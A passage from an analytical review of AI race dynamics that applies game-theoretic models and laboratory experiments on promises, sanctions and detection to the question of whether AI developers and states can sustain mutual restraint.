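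A winner-take-all prize makes restraint harder to sustain in two ways. It increases T, the payoff from racing alone. If T were 10 instead of 5, the required detection probability at a δ of 0.9 would be 39 per cent, and if T were above 21, even certain detection would not be enough. The prize also lowers δ, because a developer that expects to win outright with one secret sprint has little reason to fear how its rivals might respond. Some models have very large prizes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the final prize is 100, while each round along the way is worth 4.

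Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats a secret sprint as a single gamble of this kind. Two countries have paused frontier AI development. A country that keeps to the pause receives a payoff of 2.5. If it secretly advances, it receives 3.2 if the other side fails to respond in time, and 1.0 if the other side finds out and restarts. The gamble stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. The payoffs are illustrative, but they show that a sprint can be likely to succeed even when it is not worth trying. At that threshold, a sprint would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

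Timely discovery also gets harder as a pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing while capabilities stand still, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year in and 5.7 months if it began after two years. The countries can respond by paying for closer monitoring, but after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than they gain from the pause. Developers that rely on incidental observation can't simply buy more of it. If leaks and similar sources exposed a secret programme once every 25 months on average, Gan's formula implies that the pause would stop deterring cheating after about eight months.

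### More participants

As in the one-off game, extra rivals weaken restraint. Suppose that each rival has a 2 per cent chance per period of abandoning restraint for its own reasons, such as a new chief executive or a nervous investor, and that one departure makes everyone race. A then gains less from keeping its word, because restraint is less likely to last. At a δ of 0.9, the detection probability needed to keep A restrained rises from 11 per cent without this risk to 13 per cent with one such rival, 23 per cent with five and 36 per cent with ten.

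On the other hand, more rivals means more observers. If each of five rivals has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing a defection, the chance that at least one notices is about 23 per cent, which is close to the chance required with five rivals. With a single rival, the chance is only 5 per cent, far below the 13 per cent required. This comparison assumes that whoever notices tells the others and that they believe the report.

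### False alarms

So far, B has raced only when A has cheated. Real evidence is more ambiguous, since a burst of hiring or a large order for chips might or might not indicate a secret training run.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel whose members have agreed to limit output to keep the price up. They can't see one another's output, only the market price, which falls if someone overproduces but also if demand is weak. The members therefore choose a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed number of periods and then go back to restricting output.

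In this equilibrium, "no firm ever defects from the cartel", and every member knows it. When the price falls, they all understand that weak demand is to blame, but they start a price war anyway. If they did not, each would realise that it could overproduce without risk, and the restraint would end. Honest parties therefore have to punish one another occasionally, even though none has cheated. In a numerical example close to estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s, a price war has a 2.5 per cent chance of starting in each week of cooperation and lasts ten weeks. The cartel then has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in them.

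The same reasoning applies to the payoff table. Let f be the chance per period that B sees convincing evidence of a defection when there has been none, and q the chance that it sees such evidence when A has raced. If B responds by racing permanently, the condition becomes q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2f. At a δ of 0.9, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent raises the required q from 11 to 21 per cent. False alarms at that rate would also end the arrangement after 20 periods on average, even if neither developer defects.

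Temporary punishments are more forgiving, and better evidence allows them to be shorter, so honest developers spend less time racing. With the same δ and false alarm rate, if q is 50 per cent, racing for four periods after each alarm is enough to deter cheating, and honest developers would race about a sixth of the time. If q is only 30 per cent, each punishment has to last eight periods, and they would race more than a quarter of the time.

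AI developers are in a worse position than cartel members in one respect. Prices can return to their earlier level after a price war, but models trained during a race still exist when it ends, so each race started by a false alarm would permanently advance capabilities.

### When each developer sees something different

Cartel members in Green and Porter's model all see the same price, so they always agree on whether they are in a price war. AI developers mostly learn about their rivals from separate sources. If developer A hears a rumour and starts racing in response, developer B, which hasn't heard it, will see this as an unprovoked defection.

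Wolitzky shows that restraint can fail even when each side's signals about the other are nearly accurate. Suppose that A and B each get a private signal of what the other did, with a small and independent chance of error. Each is supposed to hold back, and to punish the other after a bad signal. But if B is sure that A is following this plan, B will attribute a bad signal to error, however unlikely, because B considers defection impossible. Since errors are independent, B also has no reason to think that A has seen a bad signal, so B keeps holding back. A can predict this and race without fear of punishment, so the plan fails. The argument holds for any error rate above zero, although cooperation would be easy if there were no errors.

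Players can sometimes sustain cooperation by randomising, but Wolitzky calls these constructions delicate. A more practical remedy is for developers to respond only to evidence they are all likely to have seen. If signals are nearly accurate and highly correlated, a developer that sees a bad one can be fairly sure that the others have seen it too, and the trigger works again. A published leak therefore supports cooperation better than an equally reliable private tip.

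Developers can also tell each other what they have seen. Matsushima and Kandori (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, consider firms that see their own sales but not one another's secret price cuts. A firm with poor sales may suspect cheating while the others suspect nothing. The paper constructs equilibria in which the firms voluntarily report what they have observed, and proves that these reports can restore cooperation among patient firms. Spector (2019), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, finds that unverifiable sales reports can help firms collude even if the true figures come out later, because firms can use the reports to adjust their market shares instead of starting a price war.

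In a long relationship, developers can therefore use cheap talk to compare evidence as well as to make promises. They may have less reason to lie about the evidence than about their own intentions. But Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, points out that they do have a reason to keep quiet, because a player who reports a suspicion may trigger a punishment that hurts the player too. This is less of a problem with three or more players, because the group may be able to detect a defection without hearing from everyone. Compte also shows that players can reduce the losses from deterrence by holding back their observations and revealing them later. For developers, this might mean comparing evidence at intervals instead of reacting to each rumour.

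### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Reluctance to report cheating is part of a wider problem, which is that punishing a cheater by racing also hurts the punisher. Suppose B has just caught A racing, and δ is 0.9. Each can expect a total of 10 if both now race for good, but 30 if they return to mutual restraint. A will therefore propose a return to restraint, and B does better by agreeing. But if A knew beforehand that B would agree, the threat of punishment did not deter A from racing. Game theorists call this the problem of renegotiation.

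One answer is a punishment that benefits the injured party. After cheating, A could hold back alone for two periods while B races, and then both would return to restraint. B gets 5 in each of those periods instead of 3, so it has no reason to let A off. A gets nothing for two periods, but accepts this because refusing would only prolong the punishment. At a δ of 0.9, this deters cheating if the detection probability is at least 39 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for a grim trigger that everyone believes would be carried out. However, B would somehow have to observe A's restraint during the punishment, since A has just shown that its assurances are unreliable.

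The problem gets worse when racing is dangerous. In the prisoner's dilemma, B prefers mutual racing, which gives it 1, to holding back alone, which gives it 0. If a race between two developers were dangerous enough to make mutual racing worth less than 0, B would do better to keep holding back even after catching A racing, so A could race without fear of a response.

Gan shows that, with two countries, the threat to restart is credible if and only if restarting recovers enough strategic value to outweigh the extra development cost and risk of catastrophe. In the main example, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one country advances and 40 per cent if both do. Restarting is then worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6, so the threat is credible. If the chance with both advancing were above about 53 per cent, waiting would be better and the threat would not be credible, but the temptation to advance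 alone would be just as strong.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more optimistic result. In their model of pacing, the threat to race is credible as long as the danger is moderate. When the danger is high enough to undermine the threat, it also makes racing alone unattractive, so the firms no longer need the threat. The results differ because Gan assumes that a second racer doubles the chance of catastrophe, while Fudenberg and Koh assume that danger depends only on the most advanced AI model in existence. Under their assumption, a second developer that joins the race without taking the lead adds no danger.

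If each additional racer brings its own chance of a fatal accident, Gan's assumption is more accurate, and the threat to race in response to a breach may fail when developers most need it. Their public warnings could then weaken this threat. A company that convinces its rivals it fears a race makes its promise to hold back more believable, but it also makes them doubt that it would carry out the threat.

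## Models and simulations of AI races

The danger of racing weakens a developer's threat to race, but it also gives a selfish developer a reason to hold back. Researchers who model AI races try to work out when that reason is strong enough to stop a developer from racing, given the size of the prize and what developers know about each other.

### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

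Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams, A and B, know each other's capabilities, enmity is 1, and A is ahead by 0.3. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B could win by choosing a level just below 0.2. B would then have almost a one in five chance of success, which is better than losing. A therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where B could not overtake it even by abandoning safety. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent. If the teams were equally capable, A would have to cut its safety level to zero.

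A team that knows only its own capability can't respond to the gap in this way. It takes large risks only if it is weak, so a reckless team wins only when all the teams are weak. If µ is large, that is less likely than two teams being close together. Teams that don't know even their own capability are the most careful, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

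| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With five teams, knowing the others' capabilities makes almost no difference to the chance of disaster, because the race is already so dangerous. Such knowledge can also lower the risk instead of raising it. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and µ is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent when they know each other's capabilities and 78 per cent when each knows only its own.

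The weakest assumption is that the highest score always wins, and it is the reason a close rival leads to such large cuts in safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A higher score improves a state's odds of winning by an amount that depends on a parameter m, called decisiveness. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is above about 6. When m is 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 per cent of the time. In less decisive races, the benefit of discovering that a rival is far behind outweighs the danger of discovering that it is close.

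Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect a race to become more decisive as the research matures and success becomes more predictable. If they are right, developers can disclose their capabilities more safely early in a race than near the end.

Two Cold War cases show that secrecy and openness can each speed up a race, though two cases are too few to show which does so more often. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without proving that they had them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. When the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its progress in space by launching Sputnik, the United States hurried its own programme and launched a satellite four months later.

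*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state close behind the leader cuts corners when rivalry is intense. If rivalry is moderate or the trailing state is weak, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

### Capability and compliance

Developers in these models have made no promises to each other, so they use information about their rivals only to compete. Developers who have exchanged assurances also need to know whether the others are keeping them. The prospect of being seen can deter a breach, as the detection condition for repeated dealings showed. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information plays a different role where agreements are possible, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

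Knowing a rival's capability may encourage a developer to race, whereas knowing whether the rival has kept its promise supports restraint. The same evidence often reveals both. The clearest sign that a developer has broken a promise to slow down is a model more capable than the promise allowed. But a developer that shows its best model to prove it has kept its promise may also reveal that it is only a month behind the leader.

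An outside evaluator could report only whether a developer had stayed within an agreed limit, without disclosing how capable its systems are. Without an evaluator, developers rely on incidental evidence, such as a release or a leaked test score, which reveals a good deal about a rival's capability but much less about whether the rival is keeping its promises. A lack of verification may therefore give them more of the information that encourages racing and less of the information that supports restraint.

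### When two firms would slow down anyway

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, at a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances independently at speed g. A disaster can happen at any time while either firm's capability is ahead of safety, but not otherwise, and it would end both firms' profits for good.

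At full speed, a firm's own progress makes its profit grow at a rate α, while its rival's progress makes it shrink at a lower rate β. If both firms pace themselves at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they face a hazard λ, the rate at which disaster strikes. If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, pacing is better for both when:

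λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Below that threshold, the firms race. The second threshold is (1 − g)α, the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the hazard is above this, a firm that was ahead would gain by slowing down alone, so always racing is no longer stable. Between the thresholds, an assurance could make a difference, because each firm would pace itself if it expected the other to do so and race if it expected the other to race.

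Suppose that a firm's profit grows by 40 per cent a year from its own full-speed work and shrinks by 30 per cent a year from its rival's, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. The thresholds are then hazards of 5 and 20 per cent a year. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. If it advances at three-quarters of full speed, they fall to 2.5 and 10 per cent.

A more contested market widens the range in which the firms depend on each other's restraint. If the two growth rates are 80 and 70 per cent, the firms gain as much as before from advancing together, so the lower threshold stays at 5 per cent. But each has more to lose by slowing down alone, so the upper threshold rises to 40 per cent.

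It also makes secrecy more damaging. If the firms discount future profits by 20 per cent a year, the formulas give these limits on the lag before each sees the other's progress:

| Hazard when capability is ahead of safety | Longest lag, rates of 40% and 30% | Longest lag, rates of 80% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | Pacing fails at any lag | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 6% a year | 5 months | 2 months |
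| 10% a year | 28 months | 11 months |
| 15% a year | 71 months | 21 months |
| 25% a year | No limit | 46 months |

On these figures, a lag of a few weeks or months matters mainly when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. The developers' beliefs about the hazard matter more. If they put it at 4 per cent, they will not slow down even with perfect monitoring.

The firms also need to start early enough. With a hazard of 10 per cent and growth rates of 40 and 30 per cent, two evenly matched firms would pause if safety research needed less than about 2.3 years to catch up with them. If it needed longer, they would race, because they would lose too much growth while waiting and would still be in danger.

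The weakest assumption is that both firms know how far safety research has advanced. Real developers disagree about this. A developer that is optimistic about its safety methods might think it is keeping to the agreed pace while its rival sees a clear breach, so two honest firms could end up racing.

Firms may delay stopping even when they can observe their rivals clearly. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that see immediately when a rival stops but cannot restart once they stop themselves. The hazard rises as technology advances. In one example, two firms that always split the market equally stop at a technology level of about 1. If a one-unit lead would win 73 per cent of the market, they may continue to about 3.5, where the hazard is nearly three times as high.

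### When two states would pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each decide once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C.

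Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so W is 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. In the paper's main example, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent. Its payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.6. Above that level, neither state would want to break a mutual pause, even if nobody could punish it for doing so. But a state whose rival was racing would pause only if C were above about 8.9.

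Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable between 1.6 and 8.9, a range that Roussel and his co-authors call the world of Trust. Below 1.6 both states race, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

A higher chance of catastrophe makes states more willing to keep a mutual pause but less willing to pause while a rival races. If racing carries a 5 per cent risk, a mutual pause is stable once C reaches 2.9, and pausing against a racing rival requires a C of 5.2. With a 30 per cent risk, the thresholds are 0.6 and about 21. The gap widens because a state in this model gains speed in proportion to the risk it takes, so a more reckless rival is harder to beat.

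The leader and the follower also have different incentives. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both pause. With a 15 per cent risk and W at 1, the leader would pause even if its rival raced, as long as C were above about 1.4. The follower would join a pause only if C were at least about 3.6. If C is 2, the leader pauses and the follower races, so an assurance from the leader is easier to believe than one from the follower.

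The paper's weakest assumption is its definition of "pause" as developing with maximum safety, which gives a pausing state an 18 per cent chance of winning against an equally capable rival that races. If a pause gave it no chance of winning and the winner took everything, pausing alone would never be worthwhile, however bad a catastrophe would be, because the rival would be just as likely to cause one. The paper therefore makes a better case for a mutual pause than for stopping first and hoping that others follow.

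### Three laboratories and one prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A laboratory that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any one laboratory destroys everything all three stand to gain.

A laboratory that slows down reduces the danger to all three laboratories but counts only its own third of the benefit, and it gives up some of its chance of winning the prize. A racing laboratory would accept another month of delay only if that lowered the total hazard by at least 0.083. If the three chose a common pace, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.0025, about one thirty-third as much.

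In Gan's model, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. At the common pace they would take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance. Gan took the figures for racing from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the incentive to win so that the laboratories would race at that speed, so these figures are not findings. The more informative result is how the risk changes when the conditions of the contest change.

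| Change to the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 75% |
| Arriving early matters half as much for winning the prize | 49% |
| The prize goes to a random laboratory | 12% |
| Two laboratories racing | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 81% |

A voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. If one laboratory alone slowed slightly, the others would not change their speed. If it slowed all the way to the common pace, the others would slow too, but only part of the way.

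Gan's result is much more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh's, mainly because Gan's laboratories choose their research share once, so none can respond if another breaks its word. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed whenever they like, and the prospect of a response sustains pacing at moderate levels of danger. Gan's result therefore applies when rivals discover a broken pledge too late to react.

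The model also applies to promises about safeguards, such as those in the White House Accord. If every laboratory had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The laboratories would respond by raising the share used for capabilities from 50 to 75 per cent, which would offset some of the benefit. A promise of more safeguards is therefore useful, but it doesn't remove the incentive to race.

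Gan also argues that openness about capability can reduce racing, but only if every laboratory publishes all its findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. However, Gan notes that foreign rivals would see the findings too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, openness means that teams learn how capable their rivals are but can't use their methods.

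### Pledges that spread by imitation

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) simulate a population of developers who copy others that are doing well, rather than calculating their best strategy. At each step, a developer compares its average payoff with another's and may adopt the other's strategy. In the main simulations, it has a 73 per cent chance of doing so if the other strategy earns 1 more than its own, and is almost certain to if it earns 10 more. Developers occasionally try a strategy at random, so new strategies can appear and spread.

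Developers meet in pairs and race over about 100 rounds, either taking precautions or skipping them to move one and a half times as fast. A developer that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. If the chance of that is 60 per cent, the paper's figures give these average payoffs per round, before any cost of making a pledge:

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
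| **A is safe** | 51, 51 | 0.6, 61 |
| **A is unsafe** | 61, 0.6 | 31, 31 |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma between two developers. Before it starts, each can pledge to be safe, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. Some developers keep their pledge, some pledge and then cheat, and some openly refuse to pledge. Others keep their pledge and punish cheats by slowing them down, which slows the punisher too.

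Openly refusing to pledge does not spread as a strategy among developers that honor their pledges. A pledger that meets a refuser also skips precautions, and each earns 31, while two pledgers earn 51 each. This requires no sanctions because developers can see who has pledged and adjust their behavior.

Without sanctions, a developer that makes a false pledge earns 61 against an honest pledger, more than the 51 that honest pledgers earn from one another. Other developers copy this strategy until nearly everyone is unsafe and earns 31. On these payoffs, deceiving an honest pledger earns more than being honest unless the chance of disaster is above about 67 per cent.

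Sanctions can reverse this if imposing them slows the punisher only a little. In one version of the model, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. Pledgers who punish then become the most common type in part of the range where safety is better for everyone but each developer gains by cheating. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, the punisher comes to a standstill, and Han and colleagues find that false pledgers can persist. They get similar results when an outside institution imposes the penalty.

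Developers therefore choose whether to make the commitments in the paper's title, but face a penalty if they break them. The paper's main argument for these commitments is that they leave developers free to take risks when the danger is low, whereas a penalty for all unsafe work would discourage useful innovation. The paper offers much less support for assurances with no penalty.

Honest pledgers in this race also could not protect themselves by abandoning precautions after being cheated. Developers share the prize only if they reach the target at the same time, so a cheat that gained half a step in the first round would take the whole prize even if the pledger then moved just as fast. A sanction works because it slows the cheat down. In a market where such a small lead mattered less, the threat of abandoning precautions in response might deter some cheating.

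The level of danger needed to make safety stable also depends on the details of the race. In the related game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two players who never change their behaviour can sustain mutual safety once the maximum chance of disaster reaches 51.5 per cent, but mutual unsafe development also remains stable until that maximum reaches 92.1 per cent.

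These thresholds are high partly because a disaster in such games harms only the developer that took the risk. If it also harmed careful rivals, as most of the other models assume, those rivals would have more reason to want restraint from others, but a reckless developer would have no more reason to restrain itself. Han et al. also assume that a pledger sees a breach in time to punish it in the next round. Developers with hidden training runs could cheat for much longer and build a lead that a later penalty might not undo.

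## Laboratory experiments with people and language models

In the simulations by Han and colleagues, false pledgers drive out honest ones unless somebody punishes the false pledgers. Many real people, however, keep a promise that nobody enforces, even when breaking it would earn them more money. Researchers have known since the late 1950s that people cooperate more when they can talk first.

### How much talk helps

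Experimenters usually study non-binding assurances with the prisoner's dilemma and similar games for larger groups, known as social dilemmas. Some participants can talk before they choose whether to cooperate and others can't, and nothing they agree is binding. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) analysed 35 years of such experiments, and *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of the effect of talking. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) summarises this work and reports that the chance to meet and talk raises the cooperation rate by 40 percentage points on average.

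Balliet's overall estimate is a d of 1.01, which means that average cooperation was about one standard deviation higher among people who could communicate. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a random person who could communicate would be more cooperative than a random person who couldn't about 76 per cent of the time. The effect is much larger for face-to-face discussion (d = 1.21, or 80 per cent) than for written messages (d = 0.46, or 63 per cent). Most public assurances between AI developers are written, so the lower figure is the better guide to them.

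Balliet also found that talk increases cooperation more in larger groups. This is mildly encouraging, since in theory restraint is harder with more rivals. But larger groups may start out less cooperative, so they won't necessarily end up more cooperative than small ones.

He and colleagues tried to find out which part of a conversation makes people cooperate. They recruited 334 people at the University of Amsterdam, with an average age of about 22, and analysed the choices of 276 after excluding friends and pairs who broke the rules. Each pair played a prisoner's dilemma once. Mutual cooperation paid 8 each and mutual defection paid 4 each. If only one person defected, the defector got 12 and the cooperator got nothing. The pairs differed only in what contact they had before choosing.

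| Contact before choosing | People who cooperated | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| None; they met afterwards | 21% | 4% |
| Ten seconds together in silence | 24% | 8% |
| Two minutes of talk, with promises forbidden | 43% | 22% |
| Two minutes of talk without restrictions | 77% | 68% |

Of the 74 people who could talk freely, 61 made some kind of promise to cooperate, and 54 of those (89 per cent) kept it. Of the 13 who made no promise, only 3 (23 per cent) cooperated. Since 77 per cent of the whole group cooperated, a promise was only modest evidence that someone would cooperate, whereas the lack of one was strong evidence that they would not. This is consistent with Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which promises are informative only because some types of player decline to make them.

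In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer facing one rival needed a two-thirds chance that the rival would keep its word, and 89 per cent is well above that. But it is just below the 92 per cent that a developer needed for each of five rivals, so six companies as honest as these volunteers could still fail to trust one another enough.

### Why people keep their promises

Promises can raise cooperation by changing what the speaker does or by showing the listener what kind of person the speaker is. To separate these effects, He and colleagues asked participants how likely their partner was to cooperate, then compared people who were equally confident in their partners but had played under different rules. Those who had been free to make promises cooperated more often. He and colleagues attribute this difference to commitment, and it accounts for about 15 of the 56 percentage points by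 which unrestricted talk raised cooperation. They attribute the rest to participants working out what kind of person their partner was.

That division depends on participants' stated beliefs, which most gave after making their choice. Someone who had just defected might have claimed to distrust the partner as an excuse. But the beliefs did contain information about partners' choices. After unrestricted talk, people rated cooperation as 37 percentage points more likely for partners who had in fact cooperated than for partners who had defected. The gap was 16 points when promises were forbidden and almost zero after a silent meeting.

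If most of the benefit comes from judging the other person, much of it may be lost when a company gives its assurance in a press release. Two chief executives who have known each other for years might do better than strangers in Amsterdam. But each would be judging only the other's character, and the decision to race also depends on boards, investors and colleagues.

Economists have two main explanations for the commitment effect. In 2006 Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg proposed that people feel guilty about disappointing someone's expectations, and keep promises because promises raise those expectations. The alternative is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects. In 2008 Christoph Vanberg tested the two explanations by giving some participants a new partner after the messages had been exchanged. The new partner had often received a promise from somebody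 else and expected just as much. Participants were still more likely to keep their own promises than promises somebody else had made to their new partner, which favours the second explanation.

If people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing others, an AI developer's promise loses its effect once rivals openly say they don't believe it. If people keep promises because they dislike breaking their own word, disbelief matters less, but a new chief executive may feel little obligation to honour a predecessor's promise. Under either motive, a developer can easily excuse breaking a conditional promise by telling itself that its rivals broke the understanding first.

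Some evidence also casts doubt on whether promises change behaviour at all. He and colleagues describe an experiment by Ismayilov and Potters in which people tended to keep their promises even when they knew that the message had never reached the other person. Participants who had discussed only irrelevant matters were about as trustworthy, which suggests that promising did not make people more trustworthy and that trustworthy people were more likely to promise. In He and colleagues' own experiment, cooperation rose from 43 to 77 per cent when participants could make promises, which suggests that promises have at least some effect. Part of that rise, however, came from listeners trusting their partners more.

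### Talk compared with penalties

In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1991) tested whether promises need penalties behind them. They used a game modelled on a shared resource such as a fishery, where each user gains by taking more but overuse leaves everyone worse off. Some groups could only talk, either once or repeatedly, some could only pay to fine one another, and some could do both.

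In the version of the study published in 1992, groups that could talk repeatedly earned much more, although nobody could enforce their agreements. Fines without talk achieved little, because the groups lost most of the gains to fines and the fees for imposing them. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines came close to the best possible result. Elinor Ostrom and researchers at Arizona State and Indiana universities later ran a related experiment in which participants steered figures around a computer screen to collect tokens from a shared supply. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reported that communication again did more than penalties.

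These results support talk without enforcement only where people can observe whether others keep their commitments. In a shared-resource game they can, because overuse soon shows up in everyone's earnings. Ostrom and colleagues note that the fishers, irrigators and herders who sustain such agreements outside the laboratory monitor each other's behaviour and punish people who break their commitments. AI developers can't watch a rival's training runs the way a herder can count a neighbour's cattle.

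Most laboratory promises are easier to check than an AI developer's. In He and colleagues' experiment, each person learned at the end what the other had done, so anyone who broke a promise knew that the partner would find out. Charness and Dufwenberg's game was closer to the case of AI, because a partner who received nothing couldn't tell a broken promise from bad luck, yet promises still increased cooperation. Guilt can therefore encourage people to keep promises even when a breach is unlikely to be detected. The formulas for repeated dealings omit this effect because they include only future losses.

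### Why companies may differ from volunteers

Participants in He and colleagues' experiment took home an average of only €14.60. In the experiments Sally reviewed, a model of pure self-interest got the direction of the effect of monetary stakes wrong, which is some reason not to assume that honesty vanishes as the sums rise. But the stakes in those experiments were tiny compared with a developer's.

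Television game shows offer larger prizes than laboratory experiments. He and colleagues cite two analyses of such shows, by Belot and co-authors and by Van den Assem and co-authors, in which promises still helped to predict who would cooperate. But contestants' choices did not tend to match their partners', even though they had talked freely. Contestants apparently either failed to recognise who was trustworthy or failed to act on it. In the Amsterdam experiment, recognising trustworthy partners accounted for most of the benefit of communication.

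The form of communication can also weaken the effect. According to He and colleagues, talk helped much less in a later experiment by Charness and Dufwenberg, where the experimenters restricted what people could write. They also describe an experiment by Brosig and co-authors in which talk helped groups of four only if they could see one another. A corporate statement edited by lawyers is probably more like a restricted message than a free conversation.

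None of these experiments reproduces investor pressure. Volunteers who keep a promise give up their own money, whereas a chief executive who keeps one may give up the shareholders' money, and can regard breaking it as a duty to them rather than as a selfish act. If the executive still refuses to race, the board can appoint someone who will. Competition for capital may also favour companies whose leaders feel less guilt about breaking promises. But repeated dealings, public promises and principled staff give companies reasons for honesty that strangers who play once lack, so the experiments could also understate how often companies keep their promises. Experiments with volunteers can't settle which effect is larger.

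### An AI race between people who could not talk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han paired volunteers online to act as AI developers, each running a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds.

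In each round, the companies also earned 1 each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The company that was ahead at the end won 100, or the two split it if they were tied. A winner that had made unsafe choices then risked a setback that wiped out all its earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

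Two players who are always safe tie, and each gets half the prize plus 1 for each of nine rounds, or 50 + 9 = 59. Two who are always unsafe also tie, and each gets 50 + 18 = 68 if it avoids a setback. If the maximum risk is p, their average payoff is (1 − p) × 68, which is less than 59 when p is above 9/68, the 13 per cent threshold mentioned earlier.

The same arithmetic gives the payoffs when the two players behave differently.

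| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, racing is better whatever the rival does. At 60 per cent, the choice between these two strategies is a stag hunt, and a player should be safe only if it is at least 68 per cent sure that its rival will be. At 90 per cent, it needs to be only 3 per cent sure. But players could also mix safe and unsafe choices, which makes restraint more fragile than the table suggests. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice is enough to win the race by half a step and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that choice carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback and is worth about 99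 on average, far more than 59.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. From the second round onwards, they chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. In a planned comparison, Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between the two higher risk levels. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

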